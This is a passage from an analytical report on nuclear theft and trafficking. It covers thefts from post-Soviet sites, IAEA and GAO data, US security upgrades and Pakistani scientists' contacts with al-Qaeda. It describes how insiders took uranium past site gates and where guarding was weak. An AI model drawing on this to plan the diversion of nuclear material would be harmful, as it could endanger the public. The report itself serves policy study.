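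At least two of these thefts took place at the Elektrostal Machine-Building Plant, which made fuel for naval and research reactors. In one, a worker carried almost 3 kg of 90% enriched uranium past the gates in his protective gloves. A relative of his, a butcher in St Petersburg, had instigated the theft and kept the uranium in his refrigerator. The butcher and two friends apparently offered samples at weekly markets until the authorities arrested them in March 1994. In the other, an employee took out 1.7 kg of 21% enriched uranium in a shopping bag full of apples while the radiation monitors at the gate were out of order. An acquaintance persuaded Yuri Taimykin, the director of a small Moscow firm, to look for a buyer in return for a share. The Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, soon had them under surveillance.

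Potter and Sokova have doubts about the butcher's story, despite its detail. They found no independent confirmation and no reports of a prosecution, and some Russian researchers think officials invented or altered the case to have something to give the IAEA. Most lists include it because Russia reported it officially.

The most alarming insider case is also doubtful. In December 1998 the head of the FSB in Chelyabinsk region, which contains several weapons-related plants, announced that his officers had stopped a group of employees from stealing 18.5 kg of nuclear material. An official of Minatom, Russia's atomic ministry, later confirmed that it was HEU. Zaitseva and Hand thought it was probably enough for a bomb, but nobody has published the enrichment. At 90%, the material would have contained 16.7 kg of U-235, more than all 13 confirmed cases together, but at 20% only 3.7 kg.

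The FSB official announced the plot two days before the annual holiday of the Russian secret services, and some Russian researchers suspect that his office invented it to impress Moscow. No news of a trial followed, as in the St Petersburg case, but key American government analysts believed the plot was real. If it was, several insiders at one of the better-protected kinds of site conspired to steal ten times what Smirnov took.

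These thieves generally stole from their own workplaces, which matches the assumption in the formula for independent leaks. Securing one weak site therefore helps even if its neighbours stay weak, because a thief who works there cannot easily steal from another site.

All the thefts traced to known sites were from research institutes, fuel plants and naval stores. The only credible attempt at a closed nuclear city, a restricted town built around weapons work, was the Chelyabinsk case. This fits the weak-link argument, because the less protected kinds of site lost the most. However, Ewell cites a Russian criminologist who said that law enforcement knew of several diversions from the closed cities and had kept them secret from the public.

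Senior insiders may also be absent from the recorded cases because they are caught less often. At the Mayak complex in Chelyabinsk region, the director of a radioisotope factory had his staff falsify customs papers and exported radioactive iridium to a British company for at least two years. Customs officers in St Petersburg discovered the scheme only because one shipment went through their city instead of the local customs post, and they noticed that its radiation did not match the papers. Iridium cannot be used to make a bomb, but HEU gives off less radiation than many such isotopes, and Ewell saw no reason why smuggling it in the same way would have been harder.

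### The lull and the later seizures

For more than three years after mid-1995, researchers using open sources could not confirm any new thefts or seizures of HEU or plutonium from the region, with the possible exception of Sukhumi. Ewell suggested several possible reasons. American-funded security upgrades might have been working, and officials and scientists in the region might have been taking the danger more seriously. It was also possible that smugglers had become more competent, that governments were keeping cases secret, and that Western intelligence services had become wary of stings after Munich.

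Thieves might also have hidden material stolen earlier and waited to sell it. One group stole a fuel assembly of low-enriched uranium from the Ignalina power plant in Lithuania in 1992, sold part of it and buried the rest. Police were still recovering pieces in 1997, when a former guard turned himself in. Something similar may have happened with HEU. Russia's nuclear regulator reported that a resident of Elektrostal had tried to sell 3.7 kg of uranium enriched to 21% in 2000. No other Russian agency confirmed this, but an anonymous Minatom official suggested that the thief could have taken the uranium in the mid-1990s and spent years looking for a buyer.

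When seizures resumed, most were small and further south. After the Bulgarian and Batumi cases, French police found a sample of HEU in Paris in 2001, which the IAEA lists at 0.5 g and Potter and Sokova at about 5 g. In June 2003 Georgian border guards caught an Armenian carrying 170 g, enriched to 89%, and in February 2006 Georgian police arrested a group in Tbilisi trying to sell 79.5 g. In March 2010 Georgian agents seized about 18 g, enriched to just under 90%, from smugglers who had crossed from Armenia. In June 2011 Moldovan police arrested six people with 4.4 g of weapons-grade uranium. Together these seizures would add less than 0.3 kg to the total in the table, even if all the material had been pure U-235.

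The sellers claimed to have much more. The 2010 smugglers said they could supply more, and the Moldovan group offered 9 kg for $31 million. Moldovan officials reported that members still at large had 1 kg. Bunn considered the Moldovan case potentially the most serious in years, partly because it appeared to involve a real buyer, who also escaped. After Landshut and Prague, such claims deserve some credence, but amateur sellers often exaggerate. In December 2001, Russian police arrested six gang members near Moscow who were offering over a kilogram of "weapons-grade" uranium that turned out to be ordinary fuel enriched to 2.4%.

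The fall in quantity from kilograms to grams could equally reflect better security at the sites or samples sent out by people still holding material from a few old thefts. Zaitseva noted that the Paris sample resembled the Bulgarian one from two years earlier, but nobody has found a larger stock that either sample came from.

### What the lists leave out

Bunn reproduces the IAEA's list of 18 confirmed incidents involving HEU or plutonium between 1993 and 2007. Three were accidental losses, in New Jersey, Japan and Germany, which leaves 15 cases of deliberate theft or smuggling. Five of the 15 involved less than a gram. In one of the 15, the material came from a disused reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe in Germany, not the former Soviet Union.

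The 15 incidents may represent about ten thefts. The Landshut sample and three Czech seizures apparently shared a source, the two Munich entries clearly did, and the Bulgarian and Paris samples may have. But the list omits Podolsk, both naval thefts and Sukhumi, because the governments concerned did not confirm them to the agency. Bunn counts roughly 20 well-documented cases in public sources and adds that the American government regards a significant number of others, still classified, as confirmed.

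The totals vary even more. Potter and Sokova added up the IAEA's cases for 1993 to 2001 and got 8.73 kg of HEU and plutonium. Stanford's database listed over 40 kg of stolen material, and Potter and Sokova's own list came to over 42 kg. But 18.5 kg of their total is from Chelyabinsk, where even by the official account the thieves failed to remove anything.

Governments have reasons to conceal thefts, and some reason to invent one so that their own officers can take credit for foiling it. Russian officials' public statements have ranged from denying any theft of weapons-usable material to acknowledging 52 thefts of nuclear material. Zaitseva found that Russia had confirmed to the IAEA fewer than a third of the roughly 300 incidents of all kinds that open sources attributed to it between 1993 and 2005. The United States also reported few incidents to the agency. It had reported three by the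 end of 2005, while the database Zaitseva used, by then at the University of Salzburg, listed 180 American losses and thefts of radioactive material.

Journalists have added false cases to the record. Newspaper reports in 2001 of 1.7 kg of weapons-grade uranium in Batumi and another kilogram in Istanbul were greatly overstated. Potter and Sokova complain that retractions in such cases rarely get coverage, and that the errors then end up in scholarly books and government reports.

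A rise in recorded incidents may also result only from added detectors. Police and intelligence work produced 25 of the 27 seizures in Turkey that the database lists between 1993 and 2002. Turkey then installed radiation monitors at its borders and recorded 48 incidents in three years, all but one at those checkpoints. Most involved radioactive sources or contaminated scrap metal, which had probably been crossing unnoticed for years.

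The same caution applies to the IAEA's current figures. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) counts 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025. The agency considers 359 of them, nearly 8%, confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use, and cannot tell for another 24%. According to the description of the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, the agency relies on information from the reporting state to decide, so a vague report leaves a case undetermined. In 2024, three of 147 incidents were likely trafficking or malicious use and 21 were unclear (IAEA, 2025). The number reported rose to 236 in 2025, but American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) attributes the increase to late reports of earlier incidents, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported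 anything.

Most of these incidents involve radioactive sources of the kind used in hospitals and factories, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The agency stopped publishing updates to its separate list for HEU and plutonium after 2008, so its large public totals are a poor guide to the danger of a bomb. Nuclear Engineering International reports that almost 55% of 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993 took place during authorised transport, when the material is away from the site's fences and guards.

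### Did police create the market?

Potter and Sokova write that in most of the early cases the buyers were undercover police or intelligence agents. However, they identify a sting in only three of the ten cases from 1992 to 1995 in their table, at Landshut, Munich and Moscow, though undisclosed agents may have posed as buyers in others. Russian officials accused Western agents of creating an artificial market. Zaitseva largely agrees with them about Germany, where she thinks some stings instigated smuggling and possibly theft. The German authorities banned such operations in 1996, after the parliamentary inquiry.

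The accusation is plausible for Munich, where the brokers brought the plutonium to Germany for a customer who did not exist, but it doesn't explain the thefts at Podolsk, Andreeva Guba or Sevmorput. Smirnov, prompted by a newspaper story, stole for months without any customer, real or pretended. The Sevmorput thieves had held the uranium for about seven months when one man's brother started asking around for a buyer. Exaggerated press reports of uranium's value seem to have tempted these men more than the police did.

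Confirmed cases became rare from 1995 onwards, after the stings stopped, but the timing proves very little about the theory because security upgrades expanded in the same years and ending the stings removed one of the ways police discovered thefts. Zaitseva examined 40 incidents from 2001 to 2005 that showed signs of organised crime and judged that security services had provoked none of them. Where police did use stings, they had generally acted on a tip that somebody was already selling.

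Stings also bias the evidence about buyers. Amateurs who advertise widely are likely to meet an undercover officer before they meet a terrorist, and the case is then recorded as having no real buyer. Potter and Sokova warned that the visible market of the early 1990s might be a poor guide to a hidden professional one. They found no clear evidence of a well-developed market, only some signs of its possible parts, such as the alleged group of insiders at Chelyabinsk and the southward routes.

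### Who wanted to buy

In Zaitseva's 40 incidents, police neither arrested nor identified any end-users. Only two incidents involved HEU, and in over 80% nobody could determine where the material was going. Many sellers were passing it from one gang to the next, each hoping to resell it at a higher price, and the last in the chain lost money. Among almost 1,100 trafficking incidents of all kinds since 1991, she found only one that reportedly involved terrorists other than Chechen fighters, a seizure of 225 g of uranium in India in 2001. It remains unclear whether the two men arrested were terrorists.

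Earlier reports that gave a destination more often named a state. Iran and Iraq each appear in ten cases in the Stanford database and North Korea in six, though many of these attributions rest on a single press report. There is better evidence of criminal interest than of terrorist interest. A Russian military prosecutor said that a smuggling ring had offered Northern Fleet officers up to $1 million per kilogram of HEU. The ring presumably expected to resell the material, but the prosecutor did not identify a buyer.

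The most detailed account of a terrorist purchase comes from Jamal al-Fadl, a Sudanese defector from al-Qaeda who testified in a New York court in February 2001. *WMD Terrorism and Bin Laden* (McCloud and Osborne, 2008) summarises his testimony. In late 1993 or early 1994, a senior al-Qaeda member sent him to investigate an offer of uranium in Khartoum. A Sudanese army officer referred him to a man called Basheer, and they agreed on a price of $1.5 million plus commissions. Basheer showed him and a colleague a cylinder two or three feet tall, covered in engraved words. A note about the cylinder included a serial number and the words "South Africa".

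Al-Qaeda wanted to test the cylinder's contents before paying, and al-Fadl understood that a testing machine would come from Kenya. His superiors then told him they no longer needed him and paid him $10,000. He never learned whether the test took place or the sale went through. His account does not establish that the cylinder contained uranium, let alone highly enriched uranium.

Al-Fadl was a compromised witness who had stolen $110,000 from bin Laden and fled when he could not repay it. He was cooperating in return for a shorter sentence and protection that had cost the American government about $945,000. McCloud and Osborne still find him fairly credible, partly because he would be unlikely to invent a story in which he was a thief, and partly because a second witness confirmed his account of a missile shipment. American prosecutors also charged one of bin Laden's aides, Mamdouh Salim,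 who reportedly tried to obtain HEU in the mid-1990s. Other reports are much weaker, such as an Arabic magazine's story that bin Laden paid Chechen gangsters $30 million and two tons of opium for about 20 warheads.

Al-Qaeda's interest was therefore probably real, and the group was trying to buy in the same years that Russian thieves were looking for customers, but no confirmed case links the two. Zaitseva and Hand quote an American government expert who thought al-Qaeda tended to buy the wrong material, so the group seems to have judged uranium as poorly as many of the sellers did. Some of the safety in this period came from buyers and sellers failing to find or understand each other, which is less dependable than locking up the material.

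### Warheads and moments of crisis

Bunn notes that thieves have taken only material, never weapons, and that the known thefts did not happen in the midst of political turmoil. He was writing about acute crises, such as coups or armed crowds at an airfield, and most of the Soviet thefts do look more like ordinary workplace crime. But the Soviet state had just collapsed, and Smirnov stole because inflation had ruined him. Sukhumi fits Bunn's observation about turmoil even less well, because its staff abandoned the site in a civil war. Its uranium is the only material in the table that nobody recovered. Bunn blames weak security mainly on complacency, which explains Podolsk well but Sukhumi much less well.

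The best-known claim about missing weapons came from Aleksandr Lebed, a general who had briefly been secretary of Russia's Security Council. In 1997 he told visiting American legislators that a search he had ordered had located only 48 of 132 portable nuclear devices, later called "suitcase bombs". He later gave several other totals, from 100 to 500. The Russian government dismissed the story. Vladimir Denisov, who had led the search, said that he had found no such devices in the active arsenal and that all weapons were in proper storage, but he could not rule out that some devices remained in other former Soviet republics. Lebed was running for regional governor at the time, and the ministries would probably have denied a loss even if one had occurred. The Soviet Union probably built small portable nuclear devices, but there is no good evidence that large numbers disappeared.

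There is better evidence that terrorists took an interest in Russian warheads. In October 2001 General Igor Valynkin, whose directorate guarded them, confirmed that terrorist teams had scouted storage sites. The state newspaper later reported similar surveillance of the trains that carry weapons. The claim is open to question because Russian officials had reasons to present the country as a fellow victim of terrorism after the September attacks, but Valynkin had little to gain by admitting that outsiders had found the sites he was responsible for guarding.

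If the reports are true, these groups were studying some of the best-guarded nuclear sites in Russia while research institutes with far weaker defences still held HEU. They may not have known about the institutes, or they may have wanted a finished weapon so that they would not have to build one.

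## What foreign help did for weakly guarded Soviet sites

For more than twenty years the United States paid to improve security at former Soviet nuclear sites, and Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked what the money achieved. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), Russia had inherited about 603 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium in forms attractive to thieves, enough for almost 40,000 bombs.

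In the 1990s, Soviet controls on staff and borders weakened, employers paid nuclear workers late, and criminal gangs grew stronger. The sites also had little modern equipment to detect a theft quickly or delay a thief. A hole in a fence had mattered less in a closed town inside sealed borders, where a thief had nowhere to take the uranium. The accounts offered little protection because managers with production quotas had good reason to keep a small surplus off the books for a bad month, and an inventory could not reveal the loss of material that was never recorded.

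### Taking warheads and uranium away

The surest way to prevent theft from a weakly secured holder is to remove what could be stolen. When the Soviet Union broke up, its strategic warheads were in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Moving nuclear weapons during political turmoil can itself be dangerous. Bunn recalls that soldiers once used cannon fire to dig a trench in a runway and scare off a crowd so they could fly nuclear weapons out before armed gangs arrived.

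The later withdrawals were more orderly. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed in 1992 to give up the strategic weapons on their territory, and by the end of 1996 thousands of warheads had gone to Russia. The United States helped under the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991. Much of the help was mundane equipment. Belarus received nearly 700 emergency items for transporting weapons, and Russia had nearly 33,000 storage containers for fissile material by early 1997. Congress authorised about $9 billion for nuclear non-proliferation programmes of this kind from 1992 to 2006, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007).

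The withdrawals reduced the number of post-Soviet states with strategic warheads from four to one. If Bunn's model is right that the size of a stock matters little, moving the warheads to Russia, which already had an enormous arsenal, increased the danger there by much less than it reduced the danger elsewhere.

Kazakhstan also had about 600 kg of uranium, enriched to around 90%, in a warehouse at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant. It was left over from making submarine fuel, and its records and security were poor. Russian officials called it waste and did not want it back. In Project Sapphire, an American team of 31 people worked twelve-hour days from mid-October to 11 November 1994, repacking the contents of 1,032 containers into 448 shipping containers. Three large military aircraft then flew the uranium to the United States. The two governments kept the operation secret until it was over so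 that no other country would learn of the uranium and try to steal it.

At 90% enrichment, 600 kg of uranium contains 540 kg of U-235, which is nearly 22 significant quantities and about fifty times the U-235 in all 13 confirmed thefts. Thieves can no longer steal that uranium from Kazakhstan, though nobody can know whether one would have reached the warehouse.

Other countries of the former Soviet bloc have since given up HEU from 20 research reactors. Removal works for holders that have small stocks and don't want to keep them. Russia intended to keep hundreds of tonnes, so the United States had to help guard that material where it was.

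### Guarding what stayed

The guarding programme started slowly because both governments worried about revealing secrets and the Nunn–Lugar law required them to spend the money on American goods. The first joint project was at a production line for low-enriched uranium, which is no use in a bomb. Scientists moved faster than the governments. Staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in America had been talking informally to colleagues at Arzamas-16, its Russian counterpart, and in June 1994 they signed six contracts to develop and demonstrate better ways to control and account for nuclear material.

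Reports of thefts in 1992 and 1993 came up at a Senate hearing, where the US Department of Energy came under pressure to speed up its work. In January 1995 the US and Russian governments agreed to work at five sites that handled weapons-usable material. Three of these sites, Podolsk, Elektrostal and Obninsk, were the known or likely sources of most of the uranium and plutonium in the recorded thefts.

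The Department called its programme Material Protection, Control and Accounting. Protection means fences, metal doors and cameras that detect and delay an intruder. Control means badges, tamper-evident seals and rules about who may handle the material. Accounting means measuring and recording the stock to reveal any loss. Together, these measures would have made Smirnov's thefts harder. A two-person rule would have stopped him from working alone, a radiation monitor at the door might have caught him, and careful measurement would have left less room for the "irretrievable loss" that hid his thefts.

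American teams usually began with "rapid upgrades", which took six to twelve months. They bricked up windows, strengthened doors and locks, sealed containers and introduced the two-person rule. Comprehensive upgrades took another 18 to 24 months and added motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and computerised accounts. The teams put as much equipment as they could close to the material, because a thief can get around equipment at the outer fence. At Mayak, a major producer of plutonium for Russian weapons, they laid one-ton interlocking concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium.

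To protect more material with the same budget, the Department chose to defend mainly against non-violent employees and small groups of criminals, rather than violent insiders or terrorists with explosives. This standard was lower than the one American and international rules set for similar sites, but it was reasonable against the thieves of the early 1990s. After terrorist attacks in Russia, the Department began in 2005 to examine whether the sites could withstand more attackers, and it helped several sites move their guards closer to the material.

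The Department gave guards helmets, radios and winter uniforms, and sent warm clothes and heaters when the rouble collapsed in 1998. American money could also replace broken locks, but the Department could not supply weapons or pay the guards, whose salaries still had to come from Russia.

### What the auditors found unfinished

In 1995 the Department expected to spend $400 million over seven years on 80 to 100 buildings in Russia and the other new states. Both the number of buildings and the cost had grown by March 2000, as GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* noted. A year later officials had identified 252 buildings in Russia alone:

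| Russian sites, February 2001 | Complete system | Rapid upgrades only | Work started | No work started | Total buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 51 | 8 | 11 | 19 | 89 |
| Naval fuel | 21 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 36 |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | 9 | 23 | 46 | 49 | 127 |
| All | 81 | 34 | 68 | 69 | 252 |

Complete systems covered about 14% of the 603 tonnes, and rapid upgrades another 18%. The Department had spent $558 million in Russia by then. It expected a total cost of about $2.2 billion through 2020, including $823 million to finish installing the systems and $712 million to help Russia run them.

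The auditors visited nine sites and saw strengthened vaults, cameras and alarms, but at one facility the guards had left a gate open and unattended. The Department's own panel of experts judged that the work was reducing the risk of theft at 22 of the 30 sites it reviewed. The panel worked mainly from project documents and interviews with the American teams, and generally did not go to Russia. Its findings are fair evidence that the equipment suited the sites, but much weaker evidence that staff were using it.

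By the end of September 2006 the Department had spent $1.3 billion and reported 175 buildings as "secured", or 83% of the 210 it planned to secure in Russia and nine other countries. GAO found that the Department counted a building as secured once it had rapid upgrades, and that 51 of the 175 did not yet have all their planned upgrades. The other 124, or 59% of the plan, were finished. The 2001 and 2006 totals are not directly comparable because the later plan left out some buildings that Russia kept closed to Americans.

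The choice of measure mattered because rapid upgrades do fairly little against insiders. Most defences against them, such as computerised inventories and barcoded containers, came in the comprehensive phase. The Department considered insider theft the greatest threat, which fits the recorded thefts, but it counted buildings as secured before they had the main defences against it.

The 175 buildings held about 300 tonnes of material, so the programme had cost about $4,300 per kilogram. Kazakhstan received equipment worth about $30 million for its uranium, or $50,000 per kilogram, not counting the airlift. Guarding was much cheaper at first, but it has to continue for as long as the material exists.

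The United States also spent $920 million on securing Russian warheads. It improved transport security and, by 2006, had completed work at 62 of 97 planned storage sites. It had no agreement on returning to 44 permanent storage sites to check whether the equipment still worked.

Neglect could undo the work quickly. The Department finished upgrades at one facility in 1998, but Russia kept the Department's officials out from 1999 until 2002. When they returned, they found the security systems in severe disrepair and had to spend another $800,000. Bunn told The Foreign Service Journal (2007) that the United States would lose its investment if the recipients did not provide the money, organisations and incentives to maintain it. In April 2007 the NNSA, the part of the Department that ran the programme, announced a plan for Russia to preserve the upgrades (NNSA 2007). But in 2010 GAO thought Russia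 was unlikely to be ready to take over by the legal deadline of January 2013, and Congress extended the deadline to 2018.

### Paying the scientists

Because better locks cannot stop scientists from selling what they know, the United States helped to fund the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former weapons scientists peaceful research to do. The number who took part is usually put at 58,000. The Department of Energy also spent $20–30 million a year matching technologies from Soviet weapons institutes with American companies that might sell them.

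The Nuclear Cities Initiative tried to bring ordinary business to Russia's closed cities. One project, a computing centre in Sarov (formerly Arzamas-16), wrote software for sale abroad. The initiative had a budget of $30 million in 2001, but the Bush administration requested only $6.6 million for the next year. The programme ended in late 2003 because the United States and Russia could not agree on liability protections.

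These schemes were better suited to keeping hostile governments from hiring Soviet bomb designers than to preventing thefts like those on record. The known thieves held junior jobs, and grants to physicists would not have helped Smirnov, who wanted money for a refrigerator. The count of 58,000 is also a poor measure of success, since it includes people who would never have sold their knowledge.

### Whether the upgrades explain the fall in thefts

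Known thefts became rare after mid-1995, a few months after the agreement on the first five sites. A complete system took two or three years to install, so the upgrades cannot explain much of the early lull.

They are a more plausible explanation for the later years. By February 2001, 58% of the buildings at civilian and naval fuel sites had complete systems, compared with 7% at the weapons laboratories, so the work had gone furthest at roughly the kinds of site where thieves had succeeded. Complete systems covered 14% of the material but may have removed considerably more than 14% of the risk.

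Russia's economic recovery has the same timing problem. The economy was still weak in the quiet years after 1995 and collapsed again in 1998. Regular wages probably reduced the temptation to steal in the 2000s, but the upgrades were spreading in the same years, and the theft records are not enough to separate the two effects.

Russia's security services may also have helped. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) cites an expert who said the services had taken greater control of the closed cities, which hold the vast majority of Russia's nuclear material, and that this may have reduced the near-term threat from insiders. This could help explain why the closed cities have had little reported trouble, but it explains less about the research institutes and naval stores that lost material in the early 1990s.

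The end of German stings in 1996 is a weaker explanation. Most of the early cases apparently came to light in other ways, and a change in German police methods is unlikely to have made nearly all of those disappear as well.

Concealment is harder to dismiss, because a skilled thief would leave no trace and embarrassed ministry officials might not report a theft. No confirmed seizure after 1995 reached a kilogram, which is some evidence against large undiscovered thefts. However, the uranium missing from Sukhumi has never turned up on the market.

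A proper test of the upgrades would compare thefts at upgraded sites with thefts at sites still waiting for them. Apart from Sukhumi, only two of the 13 confirmed cases date from after 1995, and nobody knows which site the uranium in either case came from. The argument for the upgrades therefore rests mainly on the obstacles they would have put in the way of a thief like Smirnov. They are a good reason to believe the programme reduced the risk, but they don't show how many thefts it prevented.

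### The price of consent

All of these remedies required the holder's agreement. Kazakhstan could not maintain nuclear weapons and wanted Western technology to develop its oil, so it had reasons to cooperate beyond the $30 million in equipment. Ukraine received security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia received the warheads and later sold uranium from dismantled weapons to the United States as reactor fuel. Russia annexed Crimea twenty years after giving Ukraine those assurances, so a state asked to give up nuclear weapons now may want more.

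Russia received equipment, training and paid contracts for the security upgrades. In return it had to let Americans into some of its most secret buildings to check the designs and confirm that the equipment was in place. In 2001 it was keeping them out of 104 buildings that held hundreds of tonnes of nuclear material. In 2003 GAO still blamed slow progress on the lack of access and saw little reason to expect a change.

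Remote video monitoring later allowed work at some sensitive buildings. But Russia still did not allow work at two plants where it assembled and dismantled warheads. The Department believed these plants held hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable material. In November 2004 it showed senior Russian officials around Pantex, the only American plant of the same kind, in the hope of a return visit. Russia refused, and also rejected an offer of help that required no access.

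Foreign help therefore reached the research institutes and naval stores more easily than the plants at the centre of the weapons complex. Excluding the central plants did less harm if they had the best Russian security, as one might expect, but outsiders could not check whether they did.

### Russia after 2014

The main legal agreement for American assistance expired in June 2013, although work on nuclear material continued under another. In December 2014, after Russia's intervention in Ukraine and the American sanctions that followed, Russia ended nearly all the cooperation. The Department had expected it to continue until 2018.

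The auditors could not calculate how much work remained because the Department's records were incomplete. At one site, several kilometres of modern fencing, with guard towers and sensors, were not fully installed. At another, Russia ended cooperation before signing contracts for a $1 million guard building closer to the material and $300,000 of new alarm software.

The Department had also rated how well each of 25 Russian sites could maintain its own security, in areas such as training, repairs and testing. Between the ratings GAO reviewed in 2010 and the last ones, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high scores rose by about half and the number of low scores fell by about half. Many sites still had low scores in some areas. American staff worried most often about slow guards, too little testing, uncertain funding, weak physical protection, poor security habits and lack of access.

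Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*, judged the risk of theft in Russia to be moderate. They thought that security had improved drastically since the 1990s but that the risk was rising again with the end of most cooperation, a greater terrorist threat and economic uncertainty.

In 2020 a small project with Russia's civilian nuclear regulator was still running and had helped with 11 regulations. Outsiders did not know how well the sites were following them, and fines for breaking them were thought to be negligible. GAO spoke to six non-governmental experts, none of whom had access to the sites. They believed that Russian sites had probably kept up their defences against outsiders but were probably not doing enough about insiders. They also pointed to corruption, terrorist groups near some closed cities, and the large number of places where Russia kept its material.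 Russia had refused to let GAO's auditors interview its officials.

American law had also become an obstacle. Starting with the 2015 budget, Congress largely barred the Department from funding nuclear security in Russia unless the energy secretary granted a waiver, and by 2020 no secretary had done so. Russia would discuss security only together with nuclear energy and science, and no longer wanted to be treated as an aid recipient.

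The most recent direct American assessments of the sites date mainly from 2014 or earlier, when some of the first cameras and monitors were already obsolete. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made new visits even less likely. The assessments are now so old that they are little help in judging whether a particular Russian site is secure in 2026. Governments may know more from secret intelligence.

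### Complacency and outside pressure

Bunn expects security to decay even without a political rupture. In his account, it stays much the same for long periods, improves suddenly after a shock, and then slowly weakens as people forget. He says the underlying cause is complacency, the belief that nuclear terrorism is not a serious threat and that existing security is good enough.

His main evidence comes from the United States. In the 1950s and 1960s, the government set no security rules for private companies that held weapons-usable material, because it assumed they would protect anything so valuable. Official investigators later photographed 48 kg of HEU unguarded on a trolley at an airport. One plant with enough plutonium for many bombs had a single guard by day and none at night.

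In the mid-1960s hundreds of kilograms of HEU appeared to be missing from a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Bunn thinks senior managers probably stole it for Israel, though he doubts anyone will ever know for sure. The government tightened its accounting rules and in 1970 began requiring private companies to provide some protection for nuclear material. The attack on the 1972 Munich Olympics led to stricter requirements in 1973. After a review in 1985 the Department of Energy spent about $1.5 billion on upgrades, but within a few years the budgets were falling again. The attacks of September 2001 led to more improvements.

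Companies and site managers resisted each change, and Bunn found that their satisfaction with existing security seemed unrelated to how good it was. A holder's assurances are therefore poor evidence that its security is good, even when the holder has never lost anything.

The Russian programme partly fits this pattern. The thefts of 1992 and 1993 helped to start it, and in 2005 the American and Russian presidents agreed in Bratislava on deadlines for finishing parts of the work. But GAO said the facility that Americans could not visit was in disrepair because the site could not maintain its equipment, which suggests a lack of means as well as concern. Bunn's theory is also hard to disprove, because there is nearly always some recent shock to credit for an improvement.

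More usefully, Bunn argues that governments can create the shock themselves. In the United States, congressional investigations, and tests in which mock attackers defeated the guards, sometimes led to major improvements without any theft. He says American officials helped bring about the Bratislava agreement by briefing both governments on continuing weaknesses. He also proposed that a small intelligence team try to buy material for a bomb. If the team succeeded, it would expose a weak site, and if it failed, that would suggest that terrorists would probably fail too. Given the history of stings in Germany, such a team would have to avoid encouraging the thefts it was looking for.

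Wider international pressure has come mainly from a UN resolution and a series of summits. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, legally obliges every state to provide "appropriate effective" security and accounting for its nuclear stocks. This duty applies even to states that decline American help, but the wording leaves much room to argue about what is appropriate. At the nuclear security summits, which began in 2010, dozens of leaders met and made commitments of their own. Bunn thought the summits had persuaded some policymakers that the threat was real, but that many countries still saw it as an American problem.

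Even a state that accepts advice can be slow to act on it. Some time between 2005 and 2010, an American team visited a foreign site with enough highly enriched uranium to belong in the highest security category. The site had no perimeter fence, intrusion sensors, video surveillance or vehicle barriers. The host government agreed to install them, but when congressional auditors visited in 2010 or 2011, workers were still building the fence.

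## Pakistani scientists, militants and attacks on guarded bases

Pakistan guards its nuclear sites heavily, so the main fear has been that someone would help others get past the guards. Shortly before the September 2001 attacks, retired Pakistani nuclear scientists met al-Qaeda's leaders in Afghanistan. Militants later fought their way into several important Pakistani military bases, sometimes with help from former or serving members of the armed forces.

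### Mahmood, Majeed and their charity

Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood studied nuclear engineering in Britain in the 1960s and became a pioneer of Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. He later designed and directed the Khushab reactor, which makes plutonium for weapons. *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* (Albright and Higgins, 2002) is the fullest public account of what he did next, and is based largely on press reports and on documents that CNN journalists found in Kabul.

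Mahmood expressed his views publicly. He published a book about doomsday in 1987, and another in 1998 that blamed sunspots for wars and revolutions. The second book reportedly warned that millions might die by 2002, partly from weapons of mass destruction. He described the Taliban as a model for Pakistan in speeches at universities, and he called Pakistan's nuclear capability "the property of a whole Ummah", meaning the worldwide Muslim community.

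Pakistani intelligence officials came to think it dangerous to leave Mahmood in charge of Khushab. In March 1999 their agency, the Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), recommended moving him to a desk job. That same month, the president gave him one of the country's highest civilian awards. He left the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission soon afterwards. Some reports say he resigned because the government was willing to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests, but Mahmood later said he had been pushed out.

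Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, a specialist in nuclear fuels, retired in 2000 after a long career at the Pakistan Institute of Nuclear Science and Technology. News reports linked him to a laboratory that separated plutonium for weapons. Between them, the two men knew about making plutonium in a reactor and extracting it from spent fuel. Pakistani officials said neither had worked on producing the weapons.

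In June 2000 they founded Ummah Tameer-e-Nau (UTN), a charity to rebuild Afghanistan under the Taliban. Its board included industrialists and retired military officers. UTN did real work, nearly finishing a flour mill by May 2001 and raising money to buy 1,155 sheep and 631 cows for a religious festival. It also hoped to mine Afghan minerals, including coal, copper, lithium and uranium. Albright and Higgins find the interest in uranium suspicious, but it was only one of the minerals listed and would still have needed enriching.

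These projects depended on the Taliban's goodwill. UTN was one of the few private organisations that Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, had approved, and Mahmood dealt regularly with senior officials. Albright and Higgins argue that this dependence gave the Taliban and al-Qaeda considerable power over the scientists, who would have found it increasingly hard to refuse their requests.

It is unclear how much the Pakistani state knew. The scientists reportedly told interrogators that the ISI had approved their charity work and their meetings with Mullah Omar, though Mahmood publicly denied any connection with the agency. *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (Mowatt-Larssen, 2010) lists Hamid Gul, a former head of the ISI, among UTN's board members and patrons. In May 2001 Mahmood asked Pakistan's ambassador in Kabul to help pay for a road and a farming project. UTN operated fairly openly,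 but none of this is evidence that the government wanted al-Qaeda to have nuclear help.

### The meetings with bin Laden

Al-Qaeda knew that it lacked expertise. Before September 2001 its weapons researcher, an Egyptian known as Abu Khabab, asked his superiors in a memo whether they could learn more about nuclear weapons from "our Pakistani friends". Peter Bergen quotes the memo in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

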